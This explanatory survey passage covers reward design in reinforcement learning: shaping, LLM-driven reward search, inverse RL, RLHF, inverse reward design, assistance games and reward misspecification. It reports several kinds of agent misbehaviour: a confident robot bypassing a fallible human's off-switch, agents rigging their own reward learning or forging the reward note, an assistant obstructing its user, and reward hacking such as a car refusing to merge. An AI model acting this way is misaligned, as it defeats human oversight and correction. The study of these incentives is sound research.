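A reward added to guide a learner towards a goal can instead teach it to avoid finishing. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a cyclist on a line of four squares with a goal at the end. Every step earns −1, except that reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so without discounting the cyclist earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem with a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles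 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the cyclist's case, γ is 1 and the four squares can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

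The proof is short. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and all the later ones. After T steps, only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The extra return is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. If a discounted task ends, the final state should have a potential of zero, because otherwise the leftover term would depend on when the agent finished.

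Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is safe in every environment. A designer therefore has to use potentials unless they know the environment well enough to find an exception.

The potential should estimate how much return is still to come. In the three-step route from the first section, the return at γ = 0.9 is 0.81, and the alternative is to take 0.5 at once and stop. Suppose the states along the route have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the best returns available from each, and the end has a potential of 0. The first step of the route now has a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while the alternative has a reward of 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. The route is still better by 0.31, but the agent can learn this after a single step instead of waiting several trips for the final reward's influence to spread back.

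Nobody knows these values before solving the task, so designers estimate them. In a gridworld where each move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, Ng and colleagues estimated the value of each square as the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

The reward should be the change in potential rather than the potential itself. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a three-room gridworld. The agent learned well when they used the best return available from each state as a potential, but it did worse than with random negative rewards when they used the same numbers directly as rewards. It had apparently found a loop of high-reward states and stayed there instead of going to the goal.

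For Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to its table entries for each state. Given the same experience, both update their values by the same amounts, and with the usual ways of exploring they choose each action with the same probability. A designer using a table can therefore add the potentials to the initial values and leave the reward unchanged. A safe bonus can still do harm, because it can be equivalent to setting the initial values too low, and an agent may then need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once.

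The practical benefit of shaping varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the robot learned barely faster than with ordinary shaping. Potential-based shaping was easier to tune, though, because the results depended less on the size of the extra rewards.

### What shaping can't fix

Shaping can't help with a lasting limit, because the learner eventually overwrites its first guesses. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for opening boxes would be useless if its effect wore off before the food appeared. The agent looking for hidden worms is an even clearer case, because it calculates the best policy for a mistaken model of the world. Potentials don't change that policy, so the agent would stay stuck.

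Potentials can have a lasting effect on an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, because its sum of rewards stops early and the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. The potential then works like a chess program's evaluation of the position at the end of its look-ahead. In Sorg's comparisons, rewards found by search worked better than evaluations of this kind in several environments, including the board game Othello.

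In exchange, the designer gives up the guarantee. An optimal reward is optimal for one learner, one lifetime and one range of environments, and may be a bad choice if any of these changes. Booth and colleagues called this overfitting when it happened by accident. Finding such a reward also requires an exact fitness function and a great many trial lifetimes, whereas shaping requires only a rough idea of what counts as progress. Shaping is therefore the better first choice for a learner that could eventually solve the task, and a reward found by search makes more sense for one that never will.

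### Evolution as a designer

Singh and colleagues developed the optimal reward problem partly to explain why animals explore and play. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to do it. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in this liking for exploration, because two facts don't fit the older theory that animals learn to like exploring when it leads them to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. And a liking learned by association normally fades unless the association is renewed, but the liking for exploration doesn't.

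The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels offer a reason why evolution didn't just make animals want as many descendants as possible. They argue that this would be the best design for a creature that fully understood how the world works, but real creatures don't, so it is better for them to value things like food and sex for their own sake. Sorg repeats their example of people who remain afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. The fear is useful because people sometimes misidentify snakes and may not survive the mistake.

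Evolution is therefore good evidence that a reward can be quite different from the goal and still produce capable learners, but much weaker evidence that a person could write such a reward. Evolution tested designs over an enormous number of whole lives, most of them failures, and nobody can develop a driving robot that way. There was also no intended objective to misunderstand, since reproductive success simply determined which designs survived. The gridworld experiments don't fill this gap in the evidence, because Singh and colleagues knew the fitness function exactly and could try tens of thousands of rewards. Even a reward found through such a search suits only the environments in which it developed. The human taste for sugar, for example, leads people to overeat when sugar is plentiful.

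### Searching for rewards automatically

Computers can copy evolution's method on a small scale. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) bred small programs that calculate a reward for Hungry-Thirsty, keeping and varying the ones whose agents ate most. The evolved reward beat the best of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 rewards because the programs could use any values rather than a fixed list. Dabney and Barto calculated how a slight change in each reward value would affect fitness, then adjusted all the values to increase it. Their method did almost as well as the exhaustive search, in minutes rather than hours.

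Language models can now write the candidate reward functions. Later systems have followed the design of Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024. In Eureka, a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each, a separate measure of success scores the agents, and the model revises the best reward function. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, describe this as a version of the problem that Sorg and colleagues defined. The measure of success, which the agent never trains on, takes the place of fitness.

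Rewarding an agent only for success usually fails because the agent almost never succeeds by chance. Li and colleagues found that agents trained this way succeeded 1.4 percent of the time on average across ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as stacking blocks and opening a bottle.

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns how the search uses its earlier attempts. Eureka keeps only the best reward from its latest batch. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards and combines them. RF-Agent (2026) arranges its attempts in a tree and extends the promising branches. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives a language model three sets of instructions: propose something unusual, repair the best reward cautiously, or combine two good ones. Li and colleagues give a language-model agent the full record, including failures and error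 messages, and let it choose what to read. They had found that in one search of an older kind, 79 percent of the rewards tested had no influence on any later one.

| Reward | Average success rate on two-handed tasks (Li and colleagues) | Average score on six other robot tasks, human-written = 1 (Chang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.014 | 0 |
| Human-written | not given | 1.00 |
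| Eureka | 0.792 | 1.46 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 1.85 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 2.15 |
| The paper's own method | 0.918 | 2.49 |

In both comparisons, searched rewards did far better than a reward for success alone. Of the three established methods, Eureka ranked first in one comparison and last in the other. The comparisons used different tasks and language models, and each came from people with a new method to promote, so the ranking is still open.

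The comparison with human experts also needs care. The human-written rewards came with the simulator, while the search trained 16 candidates in each round and chose among them by the same measure that later decided the result. The average also depends heavily on one task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward scored 0.12 and Chang and colleagues' method scored 1.00. Without that task, the method's average falls from 2.49 to about 1.36. The method still did at least slightly better than the human reward on all six tasks, which is impressive given how much trouble Booth and colleagues' participants had setting four numbers.

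Training takes the most time. Li and colleagues say that training on one candidate reward can take hours in robotics, and a full search can take hundreds of hours. Their method helped most when success was rare. Most of the older methods did not complete a single test scenario in managing a simulated power grid, but all the methods performed about equally in controlling traffic lights, where the agent gets information about delays at every step. A language model without reasoning abilities achieved almost nothing.

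Other projects apply the same idea more widely. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robots that move among people, starting from a simple template with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the reward and the agent's observations together, which could give a forgetful agent the information it lacks instead of a reward that makes up for it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the learner's limits directly by evolving the learning rule.

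All these searches need a trustworthy measure of success, and Hungry-Thirsty is unusual in having one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can score highly while moving unnaturally, and that their system can't detect this because its only input is text. Trying more rewards doesn't help, because a longer search is also more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the measure. Sorg avoids the problem by assuming that designers understand their own preferences, but admits that they often don't. For example, a designer who rewards a car for arriving and penalises it for crashing may find that it drives on the shoulder, which the designer hadn't thought to rule out.

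## Inferring the reward from what people do, say and write

Every method so far ends with a finished reward function, which the agent then maximises as if it were exactly right. An agent can instead treat the reward as unknown and use what people do as evidence about it. A designer who never thought to rule out driving on the shoulder probably stays off it when driving, and an agent could learn that by watching.

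The agent starts with some candidate rewards and a probability for each. When a person acts, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by a likelihood, which is the chance that the person would have acted this way if that candidate were the true reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. To calculate a likelihood, the agent needs a model of how people act on what they want. Somebody has to supply that model, whether the evidence is a demonstration, a comparison or a reward function that the designer wrote down.

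### Demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner that knows the states, actions and transitions watches an expert and looks for a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this and identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

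The three-step route from the first section illustrates the problem. Suppose the reward at the end of the route is x and the reward available on the first step is y. With γ = 0.9, a person's always taking the long route shows only that 0.81x is at least as large as y. The pair x = 1 and y = 0.5 fits, but so do x = 10 and y = 8, x = 1 and y = −5, and x = 0 and y = 0. In the last case the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has a return of 0 and is optimal, including the person's. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

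Watching for longer doesn't settle which reward is the true one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simulated task with ten states and five actions in which the learner had complete information about the optimal policy and the transitions, but still found a reward that wasn't the true one, though it led to nearly the same policy. One reason is that potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the optimal policies, so nobody can tell from optimal behaviour whether the true reward includes a shaping term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

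The ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to repeat the behaviour in the same place, but it matters when the environment changes. If the route grows to nine steps, the reward at the end is worth only 0.43x. A person with x = 1 and y = 0.5 would now take the nearer reward, while an agent that had inferred y = −5 would still walk to the end. Watching the person choose between routes of different lengths would narrow the range.

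Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from the others as much as possible, which excludes the zero reward. Many later methods instead assume that the expert chooses noisily, taking action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value under the true reward and β sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. Under this rule, an expert with zero reward would act randomly, so taking the long route every time is evidence against a zero reward.

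That gain depends on the rule being roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it usually isn't, because most IRL methods assume steady discounting and indifference to risk, and people show neither. Suppose someone takes the near reward, y. An agent that assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that y is more than 0.81x. If the person really discounts at 0.5 per step, y only has to be more than 0.25x, so the agent may badly overestimate how much the person likes the near reward.

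### Comparisons, rubrics and AI feedback

Few people could write a first-rate legal summary as a demonstration, but many could say which of two summaries is better. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people choose A 73 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn the scores by collecting many comparisons and training a neural network, the reward model, to give high probability to the choices people made. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

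Only the difference between scores matters, so 102 and 101 give the same 73 percent. The formula also implies that if people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C equally often, they should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If they don't, no set of scores fits their choices. A gap of 1 could mean that every annotator hesitates between A and B, or that 27 percent of them firmly prefer B. The scores are the same in both cases, and a language model trained on them will give everyone A.

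A single score also includes no reasons for the judgment. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models, which are language models that write their reasoning or a critique before judging an answer. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model judges answers in place of annotators.

Developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

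r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Each s is the answer's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. An answer that only urges emergency care in plain language gets 7, and one that only asks about medication in plain language gets 5. Different weights could reverse that order, as they did with the health assistant's steps and sleep.

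Rubrics are useful mainly where no program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that developers can train on mathematics and code with exact matches or unit tests, but these require a correct answer to check against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews work that combines rubrics with such checks. In one study, tests for closed problems plus rubrics for open questions did better than either alone. In another, a rubric penalised bad steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed.

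Experts wrote the early rubrics by hand, which was too slow for large training sets, so models now write many of them. *CDRRM* generates short rubrics by contrasting answers. The survey treats any rubric as one guess from a range of plausible ones, which is close to treating the reward as unknown. However, training on one fixed rubric discards that uncertainty.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to show that RLHF improves results when the objective is stable and the learned reward matches it. When users want different things, or their priorities change, training towards one fixed weighting of preferences makes the trained model less useful to users with other priorities.

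### A written reward as evidence

An agent doesn't have to take a designer's written reward function literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as another observation about what the designer wants, and assumes only that it works well in the environment the designer had in mind. That assumption is modest, because experts' rewards often fail in layouts they didn't test.

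Their example is a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer wants it to avoid the grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass. There is no lava where she works, so she never tests the robot on it, and her reward doesn't penalise lava, which the robot later encounters.

*Inverse Reward Design* first models how the designer chose the reward. Write w̃ for the written reward and w* for the true one. The likelihood is:

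P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

A high β means a skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the written reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*)

For example, suppose the training map has two paths to the target, one with six squares of dirt and one with four squares of grass. The written reward is −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt path. Assume the designer could instead have written a reward that sent the robot over the grass, that β is 1, and that three candidates for the true reward start out equally likely.

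| Candidate true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Likelihood of the written reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is deadly | −1 | −3 | −20 | 0.998 | 47% |
| Lava is valuable | −1 | −3 | +20 | 0.998 | 47% |
| Grass is as good as dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 6% |

Under the first two candidates, the dirt path is worth −6 and the grass path −12, so a competent designer would almost certainly have written the same reward. Under the third, the grass path is better, so the written reward would have been a mistake. The robot has learned something about grass, but it can't learn about lava from a map without any, because lava's value doesn't affect behaviour there.

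The new map offers a shortcut over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over six squares of dirt. Taken literally, the written reward favours the shortcut, which scores −3 against the detour's −6. Averaging over the candidate rewards still favours the shortcut, because the +20 and −20 for lava cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst-case score. That score is −23 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

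In simulations, the cautious robot ran into lava far less often than one that followed the written reward. It also coped with a simple kind of reward hacking. In training, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of ground, but on lava one read "grass" and the other "target". The posterior favoured neither sensor, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one. In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava, only fifty raw measurements per square. The method still worked well when the designer based the reward on those measurements, but less well when she used a classifier that could mistake lava for a target.

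The robot's caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold as firmly as lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will have to ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers' errors are random. Many participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study made the same error, ranking situations by how good they seemed, and a model that assumes random errors would not capture this pattern.

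### Assistance games

Inferring a person's reward leaves open what the robot should do with it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't then try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, which the robot has to learn.

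Inferring the reward can be described as a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but the reward function has a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, because the robot helps more when it knows θ.

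In one example, a person who wants office supplies makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. With θ = 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so an efficient expert makes two of them, for a reward of 1.02. The robot infers that the person prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the reward is 1.00, but a robot that recognizes this choice as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. IRL's standard assumption that people act as if no one were learning from them is therefore wrong for anyone who knows a robot is watching.

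A robot in this position also has a reason to ask before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, lets a robot carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the person, a bad one −20, and switching off 0.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong one time in five |
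|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

Asking is valuable because the person stops the bad plans. The more confident the robot is, the less it gains from asking, and at 99 percent confidence it does better to bypass a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder assumption, that people err mainly when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. Their example of justified confidence is a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler passenger switch it off. A robot that is confident but mistaken would have the same incentive to bypass the person, so whether a robot defers when it should depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

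How a robot interprets people's actions also determines whether they can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants shape A, which needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal-minded robot assumes that someone building B would choose the side half the time, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of A. If the robot was initially 25 percent confident that the person wanted A, it is now 40 percent confident, so it still builds B, and nothing the person can do on that turn will stop it.

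Lazarski and Fisac's alternative robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood. Under that assumption, someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that move can't mean A. The robot therefore infers that a block at the side means A. Critics worry that this inference fails if the person isn't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

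Assistance games are very hard to solve in general, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe. For years researchers tested them only on tasks with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward they share, and each wrong one subtracts 1. PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to build next to nothing, because most of its blocks were wrong early in training. The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

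With a simulated human, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with RLHF, because annotators would struggle to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up. The experiment therefore doesn't test their argument that RLHF rewards fooling the annotators and discourages clarifying questions.

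They also sketch a version for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge. But the judge is still a grader, and someone has to choose it and write the tasks.

### When people are wrong about the machine

All of these methods are meant to find a true reward that the person has in mind. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) object in *Expectation Alignment* that the person may not have one. People choose a reward by imagining what the machine will do with it, and they can be wrong.

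Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other. Any reward that she thinks is correct will then make the robot press the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no single reward is right both for the task as she understands it and for the real task, and that inverse reward design can't succeed in such cases.

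The proof depends on defining reward as a function of only the current state and action. The robot takes no action in the end states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If rewards can also depend on the next state, as in the definition at the start, she can give a reward of 1 for arriving in the safe state, which is correct whichever way the switches are wired.

The objection is stronger for other kinds of evidence. If the supervisor presses the wrong switch while demonstrating the task, an IRL agent that assumes she knows the wiring will infer that she wants the unsafe state. When people write a reward, they also leave out whatever they think can't happen, such as a robot jumping onto the table.

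Mechergui and Sreedharan instead infer which states the person expects the robot to visit or avoid, and how often. An expectation such as "never enter the unsafe state" still applies to the real task even if the person misunderstands that task. Their algorithm uses the written reward to work out what the person might have expected, then queries her. A defender of inverse reward design could reply that it already includes the environment the designer had in mind, and that her mistakes could be represented there. Under either approach, the agent needs a model of what she believes as well as what she wants.

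### Steering the answer

An agent that learns its reward while acting on it can get more reward by influencing what it learns, as with the assistant's leading question about walking. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates the danger with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if the parent says banking, while becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if the parent says medicine.

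| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each decides by a separate coin toss | The answer, but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | The odds | Riggable |

The result of uninfluenceable learning depends only on facts about the world, while in riggable learning the agent can shift the average result. In the last row the child isn't learning, because choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost the child 1 point under either goal, since 9 points is still more than 1.

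The researchers trained Q-learning agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Until the agent asked a parent, its reward was an equal mixture of the two goals. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It went straight to the money, which was worth 5 under the mixture but nothing by the parents' standard. Asking would have left it with a reward of at most 1.

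Making the process unriggable isn't always enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program gains by swapping because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

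The researchers propose defining the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now can forge the note. Forging it achieves nothing if the goal is instead to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. On the grid, an agent that took its goal from what the mother would have said went straight to the right square. But someone has to define "mother" and "said" precisely in advance, and the researchers warn that if people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be possible to rig.

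Assistance games offer another reply. The human's reward parameters, θ, are fixed before the game starts, so a robot that estimates them with Bayes' rule is learning a fact about the world and gains nothing by misleading itself. This protection is easy to lose in practice. To make training easier, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and noted that such an assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

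People can also steer what the agent infers. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that serves several people and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person may gain by misrepresenting what they want. They have less reason to do so if they must show their preferences through choices they have to live with, because exaggerating would then leave them with outcomes they like less.

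### Choosing the model of the person

When the reward is inferred, the designer has to specify a model of how the evidence relates to the reward, instead of the reward itself. IRL needs an assumption about how skilled the expert is, Bradley-Terry about how choices depend on scores, inverse reward design about how designers make mistakes when specifying rewards, and an assistance game about how the user will act.

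The same behaviour can't also determine this model. In the noisy choice rule, a person picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(a)). Reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves each probability unchanged, so a person who reliably chooses what they like looks exactly like one who reliably chooses what they hate. Everyone rejects the second explanation because of what they already know about people. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the model together from one stream of data always allows degenerate solutions of some kind, even with a preference for simple explanations.

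Designers can still test a model of human behavior against what people actually do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models for their Minecraft game. After three minutes, real players had finished 25 percent of a house. The two models that assumed nearly optimal play had finished about 80 percent, and they were by far the worst at predicting what players would do next. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players had finished 26 percent. The recordings covered only 18 building sessions by five people, but they were enough to train an assistant that helped new players.

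## Training on a wrong reward and seeing the signs

A reward usually still contains some error when training starts, whether people wrote it or an agent inferred it. How much harm the error does depends on where it lies and how thoroughly the agent optimises.

### A bound on the loss

A short calculation suggests that small errors are harmless. Let r* be the true reward, which expresses the intended objective exactly, and r̂ the designed reward. Suppose they differ by at most ε on every possible step. A policy's true return G* and its designed return Ĝ can then differ by at most:

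ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest designed return and π* the policy with the highest true return. Then:

G*(π̂) ≥ Ĝ(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ)

Ĝ(π̂) ≥ Ĝ(π*)

Ĝ(π*) ≥ G*(π*) − ε/(1 − γ)

The first and third lines apply the limit above, and the second holds because no policy beats π̂ on the designed reward. Together they give:

G*(π̂) ≥ G*(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. This is small if the true reward is always between 0 and 1, since returns can then be as high as 100. The agent can lose the full 2. Suppose one activity has a true reward of 0.51 on every step and another has 0.49, while the designed reward gives both 0.50. The agent has no reason to prefer the better activity, and if it settles on the worse one, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total after discounting.

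However, ε has to cover the worst error anywhere. The designer who had never seen lava gave it a reward of 0. If the true reward was −20, ε is 20 and the bound is 4,000, which rules out almost nothing.

A small average error in the designed reward does not guarantee that an agent trained on it will do well on the true reward. Imagine a world with 1,000 states. In 999 of them the designed reward is correct and the agent can earn at most 0.5 per step. In the last state the designed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The average error is only 0.001, and an agent that visited all the states equally often would be in the faulty one once every 1,000 steps. But an agent that maximises the designed reward will go to that state and stay there. Ignoring the steps it takes to get there, its designed return is 100 and its true return is 0, while the best policy that avoids the faulty state earns 50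 on both.

Random errors cause a milder version of the same problem. If 100 policies are equally good and the designed reward adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each one's return, the return of the policy that looks best is overestimated by about 2.5 on average. With ten policies, the overestimate is about 1.5. An agent's choice depends more on the errors when it has more policies to choose from.

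Real reward errors are worse than randomly distributed ones, because designers correct the reward in situations they have seen. The largest remaining errors are therefore in situations nobody has checked, and training can lead the agent there if the reward is high. Tests written before training can catch errors only in the situations someone thought to include.

### Unhackable rewards

A designer might hope for a weaker guarantee, that improving the designed return never makes the true return worse. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the designed return while lowering the true one, and unhackable otherwise.

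Suppose a hospital robot chooses each hour between delivering medicine, delivering meals and standing idle.

| Policy | True reward per hour | Designed reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Always medicine | 3 | 3 |
| Always meals | 2 | 1 |
| Always idle | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine half the time, idle the other half | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The designed reward undervalues meals but ranks the three activities correctly, so the two rewards are unhackable if those are the only policies. If the robot can also mix activities, the rewards become hackable, because switching from meals to the mixture in the last row raises the designed reward from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5.

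A drawing shows why this almost always happens. Each of the robot's policies is a point in a triangle, with a pure activity at each corner and mixtures in between. A mixture's reward is the weighted average of the rewards at the corners, so policies with equal reward lie on a straight line, and all such lines for one reward are parallel. If the lines for the true and designed rewards run at different angles, they cross. Any crossing inside the triangle has a wedge next to it where moving away from the crossing raises one reward and lowers the other. The wedge disappears only if the lines are parallel and both rewards rise in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

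With more states, the triangle becomes a solid with many dimensions. Each dimension measures the discounted number of times the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. The return is still a weighted sum of those numbers, so the argument still works. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over all policies only if they rank the policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

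This result is less discouraging than it sounds because the definition is very strict. Always delivering medicine is best under both rewards, so the robot's designed reward is valid, and the bad switch matters only if training happens to make it or stops partway. The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but only experiments can show how often an agent makes one.

### Larger networks and sudden drops

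Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and scored each agent on the true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | True objective | Wrong rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
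|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | Balance health, economy and politics | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points, smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Health at a reasonable cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For five of the nine rewards, the trained policies did badly on the true reward. In four of those cases, Pan and colleagues found what they call a phase transition, a critical size at which the agent's behaviour changed and the true reward dropped sharply.

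In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a side road. The true objective was a short average commute, but the designed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the side road. For example, if 20 cars would drive at 20 metres per second without the merge, and all 21 would drive at 18 with it, the average speed is about 19 without the merge and 18 with it. The stopped car lowers the average less than merging would, even though the people in it never arrive.

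A car either merges or doesn't, so a sudden drop in the true reward is natural here. The drop is also hard to predict, because nothing in the small networks' results indicates that a different strategy will take over.

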